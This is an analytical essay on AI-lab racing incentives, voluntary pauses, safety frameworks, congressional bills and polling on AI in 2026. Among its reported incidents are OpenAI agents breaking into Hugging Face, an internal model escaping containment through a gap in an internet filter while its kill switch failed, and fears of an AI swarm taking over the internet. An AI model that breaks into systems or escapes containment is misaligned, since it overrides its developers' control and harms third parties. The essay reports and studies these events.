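If the rival slows down, the company should too, because both then have time to make their models safe. If the rival races, the company should race, or it will lose its customers and still face the danger from the rival's models. Its choice therefore depends on p, the probability it gives to the rival slowing down. It slows down only if

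4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

More rivals make this harder. If a company has four rivals, any one of which could spoil the slowdown, and each has a 90 percent chance of cooperating, the chance that all four cooperate is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, which is just too low.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. The company needs only convincing evidence that its rivals will slow down, and outside inspectors could provide it. But if racing against a slow rival were worth 5 instead of 3, the company would race whatever the rival did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and inspectors would not solve it without a penalty for breaking the agreement. AI executives usually talk as though they were in an assurance game, but an executive in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to talk the same way, since he would gain if his rivals believed him and slowed down.

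OpenAI's policy has said since April 2025 that the company may change its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI said it would not do so lightly and would keep its own safeguards "more protective".

### Safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer specifies in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical skills make and use weapons of mass destruction.

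OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical." The company will not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical capability also requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release the model. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. No outsider has a vote, but since SB 53 took effect, California can penalize a large developer that breaks its published safety plan.

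Laws have also changed what OpenAI publishes. In May 2026 the company issued a Frontier Governance Framework, which it said was meant to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). But the document mostly applied parts of the existing Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said already went beyond the law in places. The laws seem to have done more to make OpenAI's practices easier for regulators to check than to make them stricter.

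Less formal assurances are easier to abandon. A 2024 post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company would not "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Anthropic never made that a firm public commitment. Amodei now argues that Anthropic influences other companies more when it leads, although he admits that leading also speeds up the field.

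### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let individual projects resume as it secured them. On August 7 it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have Critical cyberattack abilities.

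OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and its developers reward good results. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind remained on hold while the company gathered more evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

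OpenAI's announcement cited the break-in and Astra, but the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's framework had committed it to pause development if a model reached the Critical threshold, and it had never paused for safety reasons before. The voluntary commitment therefore seems to have had some effect, though OpenAI might not have kept it so promptly without the break-in.

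It also helped that the pause was short and covered only some training. Anthropic did not join. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and considered a pause unnecessary while its safeguards held. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping. OpenAI accepted a two-week delay without its closest rival, but that doesn't show whether it would accept a six-month one.

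OpenAI paused a second time after another failure on September 20, when an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter on internet addresses and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* came out on September 28, during that pause. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power companies already use them. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings hard-to-predict behavior.

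By November 18 OpenAI had turned more of this into rules. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Both changes address what went wrong in September. A safety case is like the proof a license applicant would submit, but the company that wants to train the model also decides whether the proof is good enough.

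### The September call for a slowdown

Some employees asked for a slower pace before their bosses did. In July, 1,134 of them signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who said he had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused the two companies of acting irresponsibly (Open Magazine, *AI’s Brake War*).

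On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He did not mean a pause, since companies would keep training models but take longer to make them safe. His plan had three steps:

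- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Competitors that agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law, so Amodei asked Washington for a waiver.
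- Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, as far as they could verify that everyone complied.

Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, also agreed, which was a weaker commitment than Altman's promise to match. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that developers train on, dismissed the risks as overblown. President Trump rejected the call within days.

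Amodei's requests to government were the most detailed, and they fit the assurance game. Inspectors would give each company better evidence of what its rivals were doing, and the waiver would let the companies make an agreement. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was right that any of them could delay a model or admit evaluators by itself, but they needed the government's help to safely sign a joint limit on progress.

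### Do the leading companies gain?

Sacks also accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals. A month earlier he had said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, made a similar accusation in its subtitle, which called Amodei's fears convenient because they would crush his competition.

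Safety rules can have this effect even if nobody intends it. If a team of evaluators cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of its revenue on the team, while a startup with $50 million would spend 20 percent. Legislators can set a revenue threshold to exempt small companies, as California did in SB 53. But Lawfare, a site on law and national security, notes that startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them the costs.

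In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) replies to Sacks that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Airliners need official approval, for example, and airlines still buy them. The comparison doesn't fully answer Sacks, since only a few companies build large airliners. A better reply is that some of Amodei's proposals would restrain the leaders most. A limit on using the newest models to build their successors would barely affect a startup that has no frontier model.

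In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially when led by a company that was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. If he is right, Amodei's interests are a reason for lawmakers to write the limits themselves rather than go without them.

Sacks suspected another selfish motive, saying that developers faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Outsiders can't tell how much this worried the companies, but if it did persuade them to slow down, the threat of liability had the effect its supporters want.

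### Anthropic's delay, and how to measure a slowdown

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

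Anthropic has voluntarily committed to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, also reports that the company delayed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

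Anthropic says it would accept a wait of 60 to 90 days if its rivals had to wait too, but it will wait only 14 days on its own. The difference suggests how much competition limits what it will do alone. Investors did not seem alarmed by the shorter wait. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, although other news can move a share price.

Rivals would also need to know whether Anthropic was keeping its word. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Outside evaluators could check these figures, but they may not be free to publish what they find. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluator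 METR, examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected them, but competitors and the public have to trust its judgment of the redacted evidence.

Choosing what to limit is difficult too. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

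In December, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but objected that loss misses everything a model learns afterward in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the paper, gives his figures for two OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
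|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He wants to combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring, and to share data with OpenAI and others. For now, each company calculates loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the levels, and companies would need a shared test before they could adopt a shared limit.

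The exchange began when one company published data and another published its own in response. It shows that rivals can cooperate a little without a waiver or a law, as long as neither has to give anything up.

### Statements and bills

Companies' general statements sound most alike. On particular rules, and on bills that would contain them, they differ more.

Amodei opposes any law that would weaken existing liability rules or protect a developer merely because it had complied with AI regulations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting companies to pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", which is a negligence standard rather than strict liability. Amodei is therefore rejecting a legal protection that the industry might have requested, but he is not offering to pay for accidents that a careful company could not prevent.

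Anthropic's CEO has moved closer to supporting licensing. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests of the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). His proposal would not require approval for every release.

The companies differ more clearly on preemption. Amodei publicly fought the 2025 attempt to stop state AI laws and now says a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, but its president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that favors preemption. Brockman's donations are personal and don't prove what OpenAI's lobbyists ask for, but they make it harder to assume that all of OpenAI's leaders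 want the strict rules that Altman's promise in September might suggest.

The three federal bills that Amodei named in November are a weaker test of his sincerity than his five principles would be. The bills aim to restrict China's access to advanced chips or the means to make them. They would reduce sales for Nvidia and other suppliers, while Anthropic would keep its customers and gain some protection from Chinese competitors. The principles would place some burden on Anthropic, but they are an outline without legal definitions or penalties. Companies can endorse an outline and later lobby against the details, and California's legislators weakened SB 53 by changing its details.

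### Evidence of public pressure

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei's November essay came after midterms in which voters showed they were unhappy about AI, and before Democrats take control of Congress. The timing suggests that he was responding to politics, but the election can't have been his only reason, because he had already asked for mandatory tests in June, when he also called public concern about AI justified.

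Public opinion explains the timing of OpenAI's first pause even less well. In early 2026, most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast, but the company did not pause until the summer, soon after its agents attacked Hugging Face and it found that Astra might be dangerous.

In the November essay, Amodei also describes pressure from job candidates. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even if they all mean it, a few hundred sought-after researchers have leverage over AI companies that the average voter lacks, because a company that loses them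 can't easily train its next model.

Public opinion may still affect the companies through legislators. Voters' support for regulation may have helped SB 53 become law, and OpenAI then wrote a framework to show that it complied. But voters had little influence on what the law required.

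## Why did Washington choose a voluntary accord in 2026?

President Trump did not want Congress to write rules for frontier models, and the senators who did could not agree on a bill before the midterm elections. Instead, on September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House that carries no legal penalty for breaking it. A Quinnipiac poll that ended two days earlier found that 86 percent of adults favored independent safety standards even if those slowed AI down, so voters were not the reason the accord was so mild. After the Democrats won the midterms, members of Congress proposed much stronger bills, but Trump can veto any of them.

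### From a voluntary review to an accord

The White House and Congress worked on frontier models in parallel for most of the year.

| Date in 2026 | White House | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Trump signs an order inviting developers to submit models for review | Two House members release a draft national AI law |
| July | The administration clears OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for broad release | Six House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
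| August | Officials write a testing framework but do not publish it | The Senate takes a five-week break |
| September 14 | Trump rejects new guardrails | Senators negotiate over a duty of care and a power to block models |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the accord | Senators confirm that no committee will act before the election |
| November 19 to December 4 | The companies accept deadlines | Members propose three strong frontier AI bills |

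The June order departed from the administration's earlier approach. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the administration had focused on winning the AI race, particularly against China, and on removing regulation.

Under the order, developers could choose whether to submit a frontier model to the government for a 30-day review. In the op-ed *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), a House Republican and a House Democrat called this an important step but asked whether the law could keep up. The administration did not publish its August testing framework, so the public could not tell what a model had to pass or what would happen if it failed.

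The September accord, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, contained four commitments and no dates. Its signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. On December 3, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports, the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force:

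- Each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026.
- It will hire an external auditor by the same date.
- It will announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027.
- It will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by January 31 to review whether it is complying.

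A company could meet every deadline in the accord without making any model safer, because the accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish and each company sets its own minimum standards. Illinois will legally require annual audits starting in 2028. The accord will probably bring in auditors at least a year sooner, but a company that dismissed its auditor in February would break its commitment without breaking any law.

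State law could give part of the accord some legal force. A company that copied its accord commitments into the safety plan it publishes under California's law would probably have to keep them.

### Trump's objection

Trump rejected new rules two days after several AI executives called for slower development. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and insisted that he alone should have authority to regulate it (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He also dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy" (Associated Press, 2026, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*).

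His best-known argument was that the United States must win the AI race. That is a serious objection to a long slowdown, but it doesn't fully explain why he opposed a law, because his administration had already delayed an American model. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. The government's request suggests that the president didn't think every delay would give China the lead.

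Trump's claim to sole authority suggests that he also wanted to keep his discretion. A law could bind the president as well as the developers, and let a company challenge his decisions in court. With informal requests, he could ask one developer to wait and let another go ahead without having to explain why.

His opposition affected Congress long before any bill could reach him for a veto. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who could decline to bring a bill to a vote, said that Congress "may need to do something" but largely deferred to the White House. In mid-September, House Republican leaders gave no sign that they would keep the chamber in session past that week to work on AI.

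### Why the Senate talks stalled

Senate Republicans were more willing to legislate. Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms that Reuters had learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, which would require them to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The federal law would also override state AI laws.

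This was much stricter than California's SB 53. On September 10, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

One dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. In polls, majorities support testing by government experts and by independent experts, so public opinion gives senators little reason to refuse either.

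Preemption of state laws was the other obvious obstacle, and it had already caused trouble in the House. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a preemption bill, according to LawAI, a research group on law and AI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. On June 4 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have preempted state laws for three years. The advocacy group ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's state urging her to oppose a ban on state legislation. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, told Roll Call that he liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but that it did not justify preemption. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance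 Framework*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee because some companies and members of Congress opposed it.

Obernolte and Trahan then moved the rules on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and narrowed the preemption. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that they introduced the bill on July 23, only seven weeks after the draft, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. So the disagreement over preemption could be resolved. But the senators had to settle it again, along with the question of testing, in the last weeks before an election.

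Cruz had scheduled a committee vote before the August recess, then canceled it to concentrate on child safety. By late September, he said the committee could act only in a lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. Even a bill that cleared the committee would normally have needed 60 votes in the full Senate to end debate. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to avoid that requirement by seeking unanimous consent for a short measure requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. A single objection could block it.

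The effect of industry lobbying is harder to assess. At least one lobbyist took part in the Senate talks, but there is no good evidence that companies caused the standstill. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were publicly asking for more government oversight at the time, though companies can ask for oversight and still resist particular rules.

On October 16, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than before to keep a dangerous model off the market. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. The leak came after the Senate talks had stalled, so it isn't evidence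 of what stopped them, but it does show that Anthropic was calling for strict rules while offering lawmakers milder ones, and that criticism from safety advocates could make it reconsider.

### What members of Congress believed

Some politicians doubted the danger, and others doubted that Congress could do anything about it. Thune saw "potential consequential risks" and thought guardrails for frontier models made sense, but complained about people who always imagine the worst case. Johnson said he had never used an AI chatbot. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he had heard for years about an existential threat to humankind and was "not sure everyone in Congress" had been learning about it too.

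According to one estimate from an online forum, about 40 of the 535 members of Congress (7 percent) had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Any such count depends on how thorough the search was and what qualified as a discussion. It leaves out members who worried only in private, and it may include some who mentioned loss of control only to mock the idea. It also goes out of date quickly. In mid-September alone, House Democrats met privately to discuss AI, their leader Hakeem Jeffries called for slower development, and Bernie Sanders invited senators to a briefing with experts. The figure is weak evidence of how many members believed in the danger, though it fits Schiff's impression that many had paid it little attention.

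All three negotiators in the Senate talks accepted that AI posed some catastrophic risks, so disbelief can't be the main reason the talks failed. But they may have had different risks in mind. Cruz wrote that he was working on biological and nuclear threats. A senator who fears that a model will help terrorists make a weapon can be satisfied with a test for that ability, while one who fears losing control of AI may also want limits on using AI to build more capable AI.

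Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, was skeptical because Congress had failed to solve other problems, including the budget. "So you think we're going to get AI done?" he asked. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". Such doubts can be self-fulfilling, since a senator who expects a bill to fail has little reason to spend time or favors on it.

### Three stronger bills

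In the month after the election, members of Congress put forward three bills that went well beyond the accord:

- Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act on November 19. They released a draft of the text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.
- Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate.
- Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor.

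*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in Transformer, compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI draft | MONITOR | Revised FRONTIER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | No general license, but models must meet federal standards | Approval required before release | No license for models |
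| Testing | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Liability | Developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others | No comparable rule reported | No comparable rule reported |
| Pace | Regulator may limit growth in capabilities or in the resources for development | No direct limit | No direct limit |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

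The sponsors of SAFE AI use cautious language about its power to stop a model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with civil penalties for violations. Hashim and colleagues found that the draft gives the commerce secretary a broader power to block any release that seems unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators would also test models before companies used them internally. Testing only before public release would be too late if a model escaped while its developer was using it.

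Under the July version of FRONTIER, an under secretary of commerce would license the independent organizations that check developers' work, rather than the developers themselves, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans within 180 days. That would go further than SB 53, which lets each company choose its own standards. But those requirements would cover only what a plan contains, and the revised bill has no binding federal standard for how safe a model must be.

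SAFE AI's liability rule could matter in cases like the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents acted against the company in a way OpenAI had not intended, so Hugging Face could presumably have sought damages under the bill. Hashim and colleagues' description suggests that the bill imposes strict liability, meaning Hugging Face would not have had to prove that OpenAI was careless, but the description isn't conclusive.

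The most unusual part of SAFE AI would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies state and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research. An earlier House proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have told CAISI to track how well AI systems develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presented that bill as a response to the July letter from AI company employees, which more than 1,300 people had signed by then.

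None of the three newer bills preempts stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift is real, but it partly reflects who wrote the bills. The July version of FRONTIER, which still overrode some state rules, had three Republican sponsors, while the three newer bills have only one in total. That sponsor, Maloy, said that SAFE AI "leaves room for Utah", where the White House had opposed a state bill on frontier models in February. The new bills are therefore better evidence of what Democrats and one Republican from a state with its own plans will propose than of what Congress will pass.

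### Is the government already licensing models?

Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The GPT-5.6 launch supports this. Sam Altman said OpenAI had planned open access but was launching a limited preview at the government's request. The company then waited for approval. For customers who had to wait until July, the result was the same as if OpenAI had needed a license.

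The review under the June order was voluntary, so a developer could have ignored the government's request without breaking a licensing law. MONITOR would require every developer it covered to get approval, including any with no interest in pleasing the White House. One company's decision to wait before one launch doesn't show that others would do the same.

The comparison still weakens the claim that approval before release is unworkable, because the administration reviewed a frontier model and OpenAI accepted the delay. MONITOR would add a duty to take part. That duty may be why Trump dislikes MONITOR, since he would have to apply rules written by Congress.

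### Was public opinion slack?

In September, public opinion did not limit how strict the rules could be. In June, 71 percent of likely voters had supported mandatory testing, even after reading an objection to it. Even with 90 percent support, Cruz and Klobuchar would still have had to agree on preemption and on who would run the tests. Neither side in the talks argued that voters would reject the bill.

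Low salience probably did matter. House leaders showed no interest in staying to work on frontier models, but they had scheduled a vote that same week on an AI issue voters were complaining about. The Ratepayer Protection Act was meant to keep data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills, and Kight and colleagues report that Republicans and the White House were eager to reassure voters about those bills. The comparison isn't perfect, because the act was ready for a vote and the Senate's AI bill was not.

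Removing only Trump's objection or only the disagreement among senators might have changed nothing. The senators might still have disagreed if Trump had dropped his objection. Even if they had agreed, the House might not have voted on the bill, or Trump might have vetoed it. Trump's position was probably the more important constraint, since his support would have freed Johnson to act and pressured Republican senators to compromise.

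The evidence that public opinion began to limit policy after the November election is suggestive at best. The companies accepted deadlines only after the election, two months after signing the accord, but the accord would have needed deadlines eventually. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, argued in Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028. If other Republicans come to agree with him, fear of losing votes could lead the party to support safeguards even while AI remains a low priority for most people.

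Some of the new activity began before the election. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026) reported on September 16 that Beyer was leading a bipartisan push to regulate AI, and he later cited recent AI incidents and experts' warnings as reasons to hurry. The election mainly changed who will decide which bills get a hearing, and voters made that change mostly for reasons unrelated to frontier models. Public pressure would be clearer if Republicans who opposed a safety bill in 2026 supported it in 2027 and gave their constituents' views as the reason.

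### What a law would still need

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will expire. The sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Committees would have to agree on one version, since SAFE AI and MONITOR differ on who tests a model and whether it needs advance approval. The House and the Senate would then have to pass identical text.

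The Democrats' gain of at least seven Senate seats should give them about 54, and NBC projected at least 258 for them in the House. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would need roughly this many Republicans:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 6 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 13 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 32 |

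Six Republican senators would be enough if Trump signed the bill or let it become law without his signature. To override a veto, supporters would need 13 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives. SAFE AI has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none.

Supporters could make safety rules harder for Trump to veto by attaching them to a bill he wants, such as the annual defense bill. Republican leaders tried to override state AI laws this way in 2025 and failed. Supporters could also offer him something in return. The Senate's September draft combined a power to block models with the override of state laws that the White House has sought since 2025. The newer bills omit the override, which makes them easier for Democrats and state officials to support but gives Trump less reason to sign. Voters might accept such an exchange, since half of those polled in June wanted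 states to regulate only until Congress passed a law.

Even if Congress passed a bill over Trump's veto, his appointees would carry it out. Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem given how fast AI is advancing. If Congress passed it in early 2027, those provisions would take effect in the second half of 2028, while Trump was still president. His commerce secretary would decide whether to block a model, and could choose never to block one.

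## Has advocacy changed what the public thinks?

Reading warnings about AI can make people more worried, at least for a few minutes. A lasting effect on national opinion is much harder to find. Most of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and majorities already favored caution before most of the organized campaigning began. Advocacy more plausibly helped change which policies politicians will discuss, although incidents involving AI agents may have contributed as much.

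### What repeated questions show

Pollsters can show a trend only by repeating a question in the same words. In January 2023, 9 percent of Americans told Monmouth University that AI would do more good than harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities, a research organization, put the share at 48 percent. Opinion can't have changed that much so quickly. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and the two polls offered different answer choices.

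A few poll questions have kept the same wording long enough to show whether opinion has changed. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports results for a question about concern and excitement over AI, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) does so for a question about harm and good. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI* reports the lowest result for that question, from late 2024. YouGov (2025) reports two later results and includes a question about AI's effect on society.

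| Question | Share of U.S. adults |
|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (Dec. 2022), 52% (summer 2023), 51% (Aug. 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (Apr. 2023), 43% (Nov. 2023), 36% (late 2024), 37% (Mar. 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
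| YouGov: AI will have a negative effect on society | 34% (Dec. 2024), 40% (Mar. 2025), 41% (Apr. 2025), 47% (June 2025) |

On Pew's question, concern rose by 14 points in about eight months and has hardly moved since. Gallup and YouGov found a dip in concern. Gallup describes two years of improving attitudes toward AI followed by cooling in 2026, and concern on YouGov's extinction question was lowest in late 2024. By 2026, Pew's and Gallup's results were both within a point of their 2023 levels.

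After three more years of campaigning, Americans as a whole were no more negative about AI than in the summer of 2023. Campaigning might have kept people from growing more comfortable with AI as they used it more, but these polls can't show whether it did.

Young adults are an exception. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good was 30 percent in 2023 and 27 percent in 2024, then rose to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Pew Research Center also found that young adults' concern has kept rising. A good explanation of recent opinion has to account for why young adults' views changed most.

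### Support for caution came early

Americans favored regulating AI before the best-known campaigns started. Rethink Priorities cites a Harris-MITRE poll from November 2022 in which 82 percent supported government regulation. In a Monmouth poll two months later, 55 percent favored a federal agency for AI like the one that approves drugs, and 41 percent opposed it. The Future of Life Institute did not publish its open letter calling for a six-month pause until March 2023.

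In April 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research and estimated that 51 percent of the population supported a pause and 25 percent opposed it. YouGov had just found 58 to 61 percent support using questions that mostly left out the case against a pause. DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) describes an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,001 people from that summer, in which 72 percent wanted slower development and 8 percent wanted faster.

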